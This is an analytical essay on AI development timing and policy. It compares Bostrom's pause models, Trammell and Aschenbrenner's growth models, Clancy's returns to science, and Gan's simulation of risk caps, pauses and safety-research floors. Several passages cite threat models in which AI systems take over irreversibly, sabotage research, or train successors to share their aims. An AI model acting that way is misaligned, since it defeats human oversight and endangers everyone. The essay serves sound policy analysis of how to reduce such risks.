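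In one set of scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A risk of 50 percent would fall to 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent a year later, but only to 20 percent after another five years. The best pause in this case lasts 16 months.

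If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, the best plan in the model depends on the starting risk. At 50 percent, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 16 months before launch. Launch would come 3.7 years earlier than without any intervention. At 80 percent, hurrying is no longer worthwhile, and the best pause is 2.2 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick development followed by a pause before launch.

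For a donor, this would mean that the timing of a delay matters more than its length. Under these assumptions, the proportional reduction in risk from a month of delay just after AGI arrives is more than 20 times as large as from a month of delay just before. But the size of the burst is only an assumption, and the simulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* favors the earliest months instead. A late pause would also be hard to arrange if several developers were close together, since each would fear falling behind.

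Better safety tests would make a late pause more useful. In Bostrom's version, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Unlike a fixed delay, testing lets developers launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones, provided they are willing to act on the results.

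Real pauses could also go wrong in ways that no formula for the best date captures. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and discourage people from pausing later, when it would help more. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom is most favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own head start, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. Laws and treaties could delay development for longer, but with more of these dangers.

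### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" defense, in which he could make the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that this merely follows from one moral view.

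Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says that in the paper's surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner decides without considering the patient's preferences. Bostrom replies that the patient would presumably have the final say but could still use an analysis of the tradeoffs. He adds that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, and studies it because it may be part of a more plausible position.

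Another commenter argues that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments act mostly for their present citizens, and that his older papers, which counted all possible future people, were even further from how governments decide. The commenter agrees that people give future generations less weight, but says this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. A third participant cites a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

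The survey gives some support to Bostrom's premise, but the second commenter's distinction greatly changes the results. Suppose that humanity's survival adds as much value as the 1,400 years that each living person could expect after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from 9.4 to about 17 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 8 percent. With ten times that weight on humanity's future, the best wait is nearly 40 years, about as long as in Binder's model.

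The same problem appears in a footnote to Bostrom's paper, where he allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of humanity. In the second case, about 240 million people would survive and could have descendants, which is a large difference to anyone who cares at all about the future.

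The paper also gives no probability that medicine will defeat aging without superintelligence, but it does consider what would happen if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds by the time AGI became available. In the scenario with the 16-month pause, the best pause would then be 6.3 years if the starting risk were 50 percent, and 18 years if it were 80 percent. Research on aging could therefore greatly reduce the harm a long delay does to people alive today.

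Bostrom rightly warns that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. His paper still usefully shows how much the case for a long delay depends on caring about people not yet born. Its high launch thresholds are a poor guide for anyone who cares about those people.

### Where safety research comes in

All these models assume that safety improves over time at a rate set in advance. They can show how much background risk a year of delay adds or how many deaths it causes, but they leave out the cost of the research that makes the delay worthwhile.

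Targeted work on AI safety enters the formulas by raising k. Suppose that AI will launch in T years whatever happens, so the launch risk will be q₀e^(−kT). Delaying launch by D years multiplies that risk by e^(−kD). Raising k by an amount Δ over the original T years multiplies it by e^(−ΔT). The two are equal when

Δ / k = D / T

If launch is five years away, a one-year delay removes as much AI risk as making safety progress 20 percent faster over those five years. If launch is only two years away, safety progress would have to be 50 percent faster to match the same delay. Short timelines therefore favor delay over research, if a campaign for delay can succeed in time.

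This exchange rate depends on the moral view. With a starting risk of 50 percent, k at 10 percent and launch in five years, a one-year delay and the faster research each cut the launch risk from 30 to 27 percent. On Binder's measure, the two are nearly equal, since a year of background risk removes only a small part of the gain from delay. On Bostrom's, faster research adds 36 years to the average life expectancy of people now alive, while delay adds 14, because some of them die during the extra year.

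Research and delay can also make each other more valuable. The AI risk removed by a short delay is proportional to k × e^(−kT), where k is the annual rate of safety progress and T is the number of years left. This rises with k until k reaches 1/T. With five years left, faster safety progress makes each month of delay more useful up to a rate of 20 percent a year. Above that rate, faster progress makes delay less useful, because research will already have removed so much of the risk.

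In these models, work on other dangers, such as biosecurity, lowers λ, the background hazard. Its value depends on whether humanity can choose the launch date. If it can, the best achievable outcome in Binder's model depends on the ratio of λ to k, the rate of AI safety progress, so halving λ is worth as much as doubling k. Starting from a 50 percent launch risk, with the original values of λ and k, either change would raise the chance of a good outcome from 95 to 97 percent. If AI will launch in five years regardless, doubling k raises that chance by 12 percentage points, while halving λ raises it by less than 0.2 points.

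## Growth models: whether slowing all technology lowers risk

The timing models take the background hazard as given and estimate the best date to launch one technology. Growth models describe how the hazard changes when all technology speeds up or slows down. The best known is by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who have published several versions since 2024. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". If they are right, a donor who paid for a general slowdown of technology could raise the risk.

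### Time spent at each level

Start with state risk alone, and suppose that the hazard rate depends only on what people know how to build. The world passes through a series of technology levels. Each level adds to the cumulative hazard

hazard rate at that level × years spent there

With ten levels, ten years at each and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the total hazard is 10 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.10, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the world spends five years at each level, the total hazard is 0.05, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.9 percent. At half the speed, the chance rises to 18 percent.

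Faster progress lowers total risk even if later levels of technology are more dangerous. The hazard rate rises sooner, which may look like a mistake at the time, but the dangerous years also end sooner. Stopping progress is the worst choice in the long run, because the same yearly hazard then continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk was probably much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would end badly.

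This argument depends on the hazard rate eventually falling toward zero, and on looking very far ahead. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter objects that if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high, people might do better not to climb "the risk mountain" at all. Suppose the climb carries a cumulative hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. If technology stopped advancing and the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, it would take 1,000 years to accumulate the same hazard. Someone who cares only about the next few centuries should therefore prefer to stop. But a temporary halt would only add to the total risk, unless people used the time to make the climb safer, because they would still face the climb afterwards.

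### Risk from the steps themselves

Aschenbrenner posted an early draft of the work on a forum as leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In the comments, riceissa compares the problem to walking or running through rain. Running keeps a person drier because it shortens the time outside, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, a walker and a runner would hit the same number of them. Transition risk is like the motionless drops, because each dangerous experiment has to happen once however fast technology advances.

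Speed may still matter if experiments are more dangerous when many happen together, for example because the same few inspectors have to watch them all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate from new technology proportional to

speed^ζ

The time spent on each step is proportional to 1/speed, so the total transition risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Faster progress lowers this risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and has no effect on it if ζ is 1.

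The next table adds transition risk to the earlier example. Each of the ten steps carries a hazard of 0.02 at the original speed.

| Cumulative hazard | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| State risk plus steps equally risky at any speed (ζ = 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| State risk plus steps twice as risky at double speed (ζ = 2) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

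In the last row the safest speed is about 30 percent below the original, with a total of 0.28. Slowing down much further would raise the risk again, because the world would spend too long at each level. In general, a small slowdown lowers the total risk if

(ζ − 1) × transition risk > state risk

2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the December 2025 version that is consistent with this. Faster growth raises transition risk when ζ is above 1, but the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

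Estimates of how the two kinds of risk compare are mostly guesswork. In the discussion of the early draft, Trammell supposes that the present hazard is 1 percent a century and guesses that halting growth would lower it only to 0.8 percent, because most of it comes from sources such as existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability. State risk would then be four times as large as transition risk, and slowing everything would help only if ζ were above 5, which seems unlikely for technology as a whole.

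The proportions look different for AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario of rapid AI progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Half of this hazard is state risk, which builds up for as long as capable systems are running. The other half comes from gains in capability, however fast they happen. Halving the speed of progress would double the state risk and raise the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 percent if nobody learned anything in the extra time. If researchers used that time to cut every hazard by more than a third, the slower path would be safer. The value of slowing AI therefore depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time, which general growth models do not include.

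Governments may also respond to faster change with stricter safety rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can make acceleration safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. The result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses. It does not hold for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. They call their treatment of transition risk "in no sense a thorough study".

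### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Nothing in the accounting so far explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Aschenbrenner proposed an explanation in the 2019 draft, which became a paper in 2020. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk first rises with new technology and then falls. Economists had found a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve.

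In the 2020 model, the hazard rate is proportional to

C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption, H is total output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. In the main simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both C and H raises the hazard by about 7 percent. A society that always spent the same share on safety would eventually destroy itself. One that shifts workers and scientists into safety as it gets richer has a chance of surviving, even if it cares little about the distant future.

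Aschenbrenner also found a range of values for which consumption raises risk so much faster than safety lowers it that even a society devoted almost entirely to safety could not keep up. The draft calls this case "surprisingly possible". With a low estimate of research productivity, an ε of 0.75 and a β slightly below 0.5 would produce this case. Aschenbrenner sets it aside because no policy can change its outcome, which is reasonable when deciding what to do but not when estimating how likely humanity is to survive.

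Thorstad's main objection to this model, as Harris reports it, is that it links risk to consumption, while the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version meets this objection by making the hazard rate rise with the level of technology. A planner can lower the rate by giving up part of the consumption the technology makes possible. The result depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, and above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in the model only if γ is above 1, and most estimates suggest that it is.

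Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5, growth and discounting at 2 percent a year, and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year standstill in all technology would lower it by 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, but they show the size of the effect at a hazard rate that many economists use.

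Some evidence suggests that rich countries shift toward safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research spending and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But health care mostly protects the people who buy it, whereas spending to prevent extinction mostly protects others.

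### Rivalry between countries

The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a November 2020 comment on Aschenbrenner's forum post, criticized the 2020 paper for treating safety policy as one decision by all of humanity. Shulman thinks this assumes away nearly the whole problem. A united humanity would spend far more on AI safety and nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war. After SARS, it would have invested enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19 early. Real governments do none of this because each country bears only a small part of the global loss, politicians think about their own terms of office, and rivals fear falling behind. A country afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich it is.

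If the world in the 2024 model were split into 20 equal countries, each counting only its own share of the losses, a rough calculation with the simulation's parameters suggests that they would start spending on safety about a century later than a united planner would. By then the hazard would have reached about 1.5 percent a year, and the chance of survival from today would be under 5 percent instead of 65 percent. Faster growth would still lower the risk, but a ten-year leap would raise the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while getting the countries to act together would raise it by about 60 points. For a donor, a small contribution to international agreement could easily be worth more than a large contribution to growth.

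Shulman's objection goes further, because he doubts that wealth would make rivals cautious at all. If he is right, growth gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Slowing technology might not help either, since rivals who never become cautious would also waste the extra time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), supports the general point for AI, where developers' balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

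Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that real policy may be far from optimal, but argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of greater wealth. Such a failure is plausible, given that nuclear arsenals are still in place after eighty years.

### Slowing one technology

Everything so far concerns a change in the speed of all technology, which no donor is likely to bring about. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state plainly that their basic result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration. They give an example in which an unbalanced one is disastrous. Suppose that the hazard rate is

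A / (1 + t)²

where A is the level of a dangerous technology and t is time in years. The denominator stands for laws and protective tools that improve on their own schedule, whatever happens to A. If A stays at 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance is 14 percent. If A grows faster than 1 + t itself, the cumulative hazard has no limit and humanity has no chance.

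In this example, slowing one dangerous technology reduces risk because protection keeps improving in the meantime, whereas slowing everything would delay the protection too. Slowing AI probably falls between the two cases. It would give legislatures and treaty negotiators more time, but it would also delay some AI safety research that requires more capable systems to study.

The risk added by waiting also looks small beside the possible reduction. Under the illustration above, slowing AI for a year would add less than seven basis points of risk, even if it stopped all other technological progress. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research would reduce risk by 100 basis points. The delay would still lower total risk if that guess were ten times too high. The growth models give a sound reason not to slow everything, but at today's estimated hazard the effect is too weak to decide whether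 to slow AI.

Some readers have drawn the stronger conclusion anyway. 2PM, a business publication, infers that a pause does not reduce danger when danger already exists. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* ends its account of the 2024 paper by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. Aschenbrenner's own popular essay, *Securing posterity* in Works in Progress, contrasts risky stagnation with growth that leads to safety, but it is about economic growth in general. The 2024 paper says explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and it supports well-targeted measures that do little to slow broad progress. An AI safety grant easily fits that description. A pause limited to the most advanced AI systems might too, depending on how much other research relies on them.

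An older objection is that nobody can slow one technology alone. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that helpful and dangerous techniques are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep them apart would last perhaps half a decade. Clancy answers that even several years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. This is a good answer for a donor who expects advanced AI soon, but it gives little support to one who expects to hold a technology back for generations.

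In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, focuses on the composition of growth rather than its speed. Firms and countries profit from new capabilities, while the benefits of protection spread to everyone, including rivals and future generations. Markets therefore produce too much capability and too little protection at any rate of growth. Donors can correct this by paying for protection or by campaigning to hold back new capabilities.

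### How much risk growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines when society should continue with a technology that could make everyone much richer or kill them, and when it should stop. The answer depends most on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but every year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People can stop at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further risk. A year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, which is close to American estimates. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

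10 percent × value of a proportional rise in consumption > 1 percent × value of being alive

so people should stop once being alive is worth ten times their yearly consumption, up from six at the start. With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before they reach that point. With a higher γ they reach it much sooner, because extra consumption loses its value faster. The last column shows the largest one-time risk of extinction that they should accept in exchange for unlimited wealth.

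| Curvature γ | Years before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | any below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3-fold | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% | 8% |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth would make each year of life only a sixth better than it is now, and a person who already values life highly should not risk much of it for that gain. Economists usually estimate γ at between 1 and 2 or somewhat above, so the evidence is consistent with recommendations ranging from a few years of AI to several decades.

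Faster, please! notes in its summary of Jones that longer lives change the answer. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, which is why Bostrom's thresholds were so high.

A high γ makes rich people more careful in both models, but it favors a halt in Jones's and growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In Jones's model people can make themselves completely safe by stopping, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology is already dangerous and that further progress may remove the danger. Binder's condition for waiting, that AI gets safer faster than background risk builds up, is one way to weigh the danger of progress against the danger of stopping. The difference between the models also matters for the kind of campaign a donor might support. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, risk in Jones's model depends on how far technology goes,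 not how fast it gets there, so delay alone would achieve nothing, while a halt at the right point could save humanity. Jones has since turned to the question of how much to spend on making AI safer.

### The returns to science

Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science, for example by funding trials of better ways to award research grants, new kinds of research organization, or teams that repeat important experiments. In Clancy's model, scientific advances would at some point soon make it much easier for small groups to design deadly viruses, and the yearly risk would jump. Clancy leaves out AI risk because large companies now drive AI progress, so grants to academic science would have little effect on it.

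Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, counting long-run gains in income and health. By this estimate, a campaign that cut research spending by $1 billion would deprive society of benefits worth about $70 billion to people at that income, even if the campaign itself cost little. The least promising projects presumably return much less than the average.

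Slower science would be better only if the dangers were severe. If extinction is impossible, the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 percent of the population each year. With 8 billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year, about a fifth of current deaths from all causes. Clancy finds that the available forecasts fall well below this level, and that the result holds under different assumptions about population growth, the health benefits of science and when the dangers begin.

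Extinction changes the answer because it destroys the future as well as the people alive. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of present welfare. With experts' forecasts of extinction risk, one version of the model favors faster science only if the future is worth less than about 100 years. With generalists' forecasts, that threshold is far higher, at around 14,000 years if it is inversely proportional to the risk.

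In Thorstad's model, a future with a constant 20 percent risk of extinction per century is worth about 400 years, which is well above the experts' threshold and far below the generalists'. Even a donor this pessimistic should therefore be reluctant to speed up science on the experts' figures, whereas only a donor who expects a long and safe future should hesitate on the generalists'.

### The forecasting tournament

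Both sets of figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people answered 59 questions. About half were experts in the relevant risks, and half were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in short-term forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussion in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and reasoning of other groups and could revise once more. The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known by 2024 or 2030, and also rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast. Most participants spent dozens of hours on it.

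The final median forecasts that Clancy reports are for a pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Other pathogen, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

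The experts' figures for engineered pathogens imply a risk of about 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, such a pandemic would have to kill about 40 percent of humanity on average to add 0.15 percent to yearly mortality, which is partly why deaths short of extinction do not decide the question.

The experts' median estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 is only about 2.6 times the superforecasters'. The gap grows as the outcomes get worse. Clancy calculates that the experts expect 20 times as much yearly mortality from the new dangers as the superforecasters do, and 140 times as much extinction risk. The two groups mostly agreed that engineered pandemics are a serious possibility, but after months of discussion they still disagreed about whether one could kill everybody.

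Clancy treats the tournament as the best evidence available and leans toward the superforecasters. Their record gives some reason to, but it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100. The experts know more about what a pathogen could do, though people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it professionally. A donor who averaged the two groups' extinction estimates would get about half the experts' figure, because the superforecasters' figure is tiny by comparison. The threshold for the value of the future would then be about 200 years, still below the value in Thorstad's most pessimistic example.

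The experts' median forecasts also imply that the yearly risk from engineered pathogens will fall to about 0.05 percent between 2050 and 2100, a seventh of the rate for the previous two decades. If better science causes that decline, speeding up science shortens the dangerous period, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting applies. Clancy also describes the opposite case, in which AI developed outside universities eventually supplies the defenses. Faster biology would then bring the weapons sooner but not the defenses, and a donor could lower the risk by slowing only the most dangerous biological research.

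## A simulation that puts delay and safety research in one budget

The timing models assume a rate of safety progress, and the growth models mostly leave safety progress out. Delay and safety research don't compete for the same resources in either kind of model. They do in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper in which Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, simulates AI development. The simulation's main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal by the AI Futures Project.

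### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drafted the proposal in about a week and calls its ideas tentative. The group wrote it after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about pacing AI development.

The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. Companies could still stockpile training data, and engineers would still find cheaper ways to run models, so the group treats a pause as a stopgap.

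A longer-lasting option would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because most projects do some of both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so a company that used the safety share to improve its own products would also help its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of the safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant.

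Instead of setting minimum shares, a government could restrict which models companies use for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

The group would prefer a cap on risk, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep it below a limit such as 1 percent a month. Companies could then go faster by using safer designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use such a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. The limit is also very loose by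 the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### The judgments behind the numbers

The proposal concerns the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks. In August 2026, the group members' median estimates for the start of this period ranged from 2027 to 2030.

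The AI Futures Project supposes, "for the sake of example", that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap might lower the chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment, and it derives none of these figures from data.

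The 1 percent limit appears to come from dividing the total risk among three leading companies over 18 months. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or just under 1 percent per company per month. But the cap is supposed to slow development. If the period stretched to 30 months, the average monthly hazard per company would have to stay below 0.6 percent to give the same total.

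China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. A purely American measure could therefore delay development by about a year. An international agreement could delay it by years or even decades, although unused computing power would accumulate and could make development extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

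### How the simulation works

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* simulates AI development through this period. Computing power doubles every six months, and a company divides it among customers, capability research (making stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Progress accelerates because computing power grows and each model helps develop the next. The company makes the second half of its progress in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the danger.

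The hazard rate at any moment is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk from a month with the current model, k is the transition risk from each step forward, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge reduces both kinds of risk and carries over to every later model. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

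Extra computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Half of the usual progress comes from companies watching their models in use, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety research. A company that gives safety research five times the usual share therefore learns 1.6 times as fast, and one that did only safety research would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

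Nobody has measured safety productivity, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's guesses. He treats the risk cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and sets safety productivity so that such a pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Because the simulation starts from one group's opinion that delay would work, it can't test that opinion, only calculate what it implies for other policies.

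### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the company stops capability research for a short time and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains per month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of standing still, which is the state risk of the current model. The new knowledge removes roughly a fraction m of the hazard ahead, so it saves m × A. Waiting costs w. The reduction in cumulative hazard per month of pause is therefore

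value of a month = m × A − w

This is another form of Binder's condition for waiting. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386, and w is only 0.002 because the first model is not yet very dangerous. These values give the 0.117 mentioned earlier. Multiplying that by the 25 percent chance of getting through the whole period safely converts it into a change in probability. A month's pause removes about 2.9 percentage points of risk, or 293 basis points.

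The earlier estimate for the hypothetical campaign used an assumed 10 basis points a month. If the campaign instead won a six-month pause at this moment, its cost would fall from $17 million to about $550,000 per basis point, so the cost depends heavily on the assumed danger and the timing.

A pause stops helping at month 15.9, when the hazard still ahead has dropped to about 0.93. At that point, a month of learning reduces the hazard ahead by 0.08, but pausing for that month adds the same amount of hazard.

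The value of a pause depends heavily on how the company uses its computing power during it. If safety research gets the half that normally goes to capability research, a month of pause at the start is worth 0.255. If all of it goes to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option, safety learning continues at half its usual speed and the month is worth only 0.057. Such a pause also stops being worthwhile sooner, after month 14.8.

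Bostrom recommended a late pause because researchers could learn more from advanced models. Gan tests a milder version of this idea, in which safety productivity triples over the period. A year-long pause still works best at the start. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete as models advance. The best pause then begins in month 9 and lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. An early pause is therefore almost as good even under assumptions that favor a later one, though Bostrom assumed a much larger jump in what researchers could learn.

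### When nobody learns anything

If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a month's pause is worth −w, because the danger ahead is as large as before and the world has spent an extra month exposed to the current model. A year's pause would add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard if it came at the start and about 0.6 if it came at month 15.

This calculation assumes that the company resumes at its old pace. In practice, its computing power would quadruple during a year's pause, and it would then move faster through the later stages. A 12-month pause at the start therefore postpones the end of the period by only 5.2 months. The company also spends less time with the most dangerous models, which lowers the risk in the simulation by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 still raises the risk.

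This benefit deserves little weight because the simulation assumes that a step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushed steps are more dangerous, catching up after a delay could cancel or reverse the benefit. This is the hardware overhang that McAleese feared.

A steady slowdown has no such catch-up phase. If safety research has no effect, a slowdown that postpones the end by a year raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer at every stage.

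### A year of delay against five times the safety research

The simulation can also separate safety research from delay, the two things a donor might campaign for. One rule, which Gan calls a "safety floor", raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent by reducing the share that serves customers. It leaves capability research alone, so it causes no delay. Another rule keeps the safety share at 5 percent and cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, which postpones the end by a year. The result for delay alone comes from a companion paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same inputs.

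| Risk of catastrophe | Safety research gets 5 percent | Safety research gets 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 75% | 46% |
| One-year delay | 47% | 16% |

A year of delay and a fivefold increase in safety computing lower the risk by almost the same amount. They also make each other more effective. Together they leave a risk of 16 percent, compared with about 24 percent if each removed the same fraction of the hazard with or without the other. The risk is lower because each extra month produces more knowledge when safety research has more computing power.

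The near tie depends partly on the sizes chosen. A two-year delay would do better than the safety floor and a one-month delay would do worse. Still, the table suggests that delay has no inherent advantage over research, even when the starting risk is extremely high.

The next table shows the risk that remains under the safety floor and under five rules that each delay development by up to a year. In every column, Gan readjusts the rules to use that year and resets the hazards so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk.

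| Rule | Safety productivity as assumed | Half as high | A quarter as high | Safety research scales with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% | 4% |
| Pause, with freed computing power for safety | 20% | 40% | 54% | 7% |
| Safety floor, no delay | 46% | 60% | 68% | 31% |
| Pause, with everything for customers | 63% | 67% | 69% | 58% |
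| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | 96% | 99% | 1% |
| Older models only for AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% | 39% |

At the productivity Gan assumes, the safety floor removes more than twice as much risk as a year's pause in which the company only serves customers. It also can't increase the risk in the simulation. If safety research turned out to be useless, the floor would leave the risk unchanged, whereas minimum shares and the restriction to older models would raise it.

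The cap on monthly risk does surprisingly badly, given that the AI Futures Project considers it the best option. It has no effect until models are dangerous, around month 13, and then keeps the company close to the limit for a long time. When safety research is weak, the risk that builds up during those months outweighs the benefit of what the company learns. The cap can also allow a high total risk, which would reach 77 percent if the hazard stayed at the monthly limit for 30 months.

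The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, because more capable AI systems could help with alignment and governance by then. The simulation supports this if safety research becomes much more productive during the period. The cap is the best of the six rules when safety research scales with computing power, and narrowly the best when the productivity of safety research triples. The simulated cap is cruder than the real proposal because it lets a company respond only by slowing down and moving computing power into safety research, while the group hopes that companies would choose safer designs.

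### Who pays for the extra research

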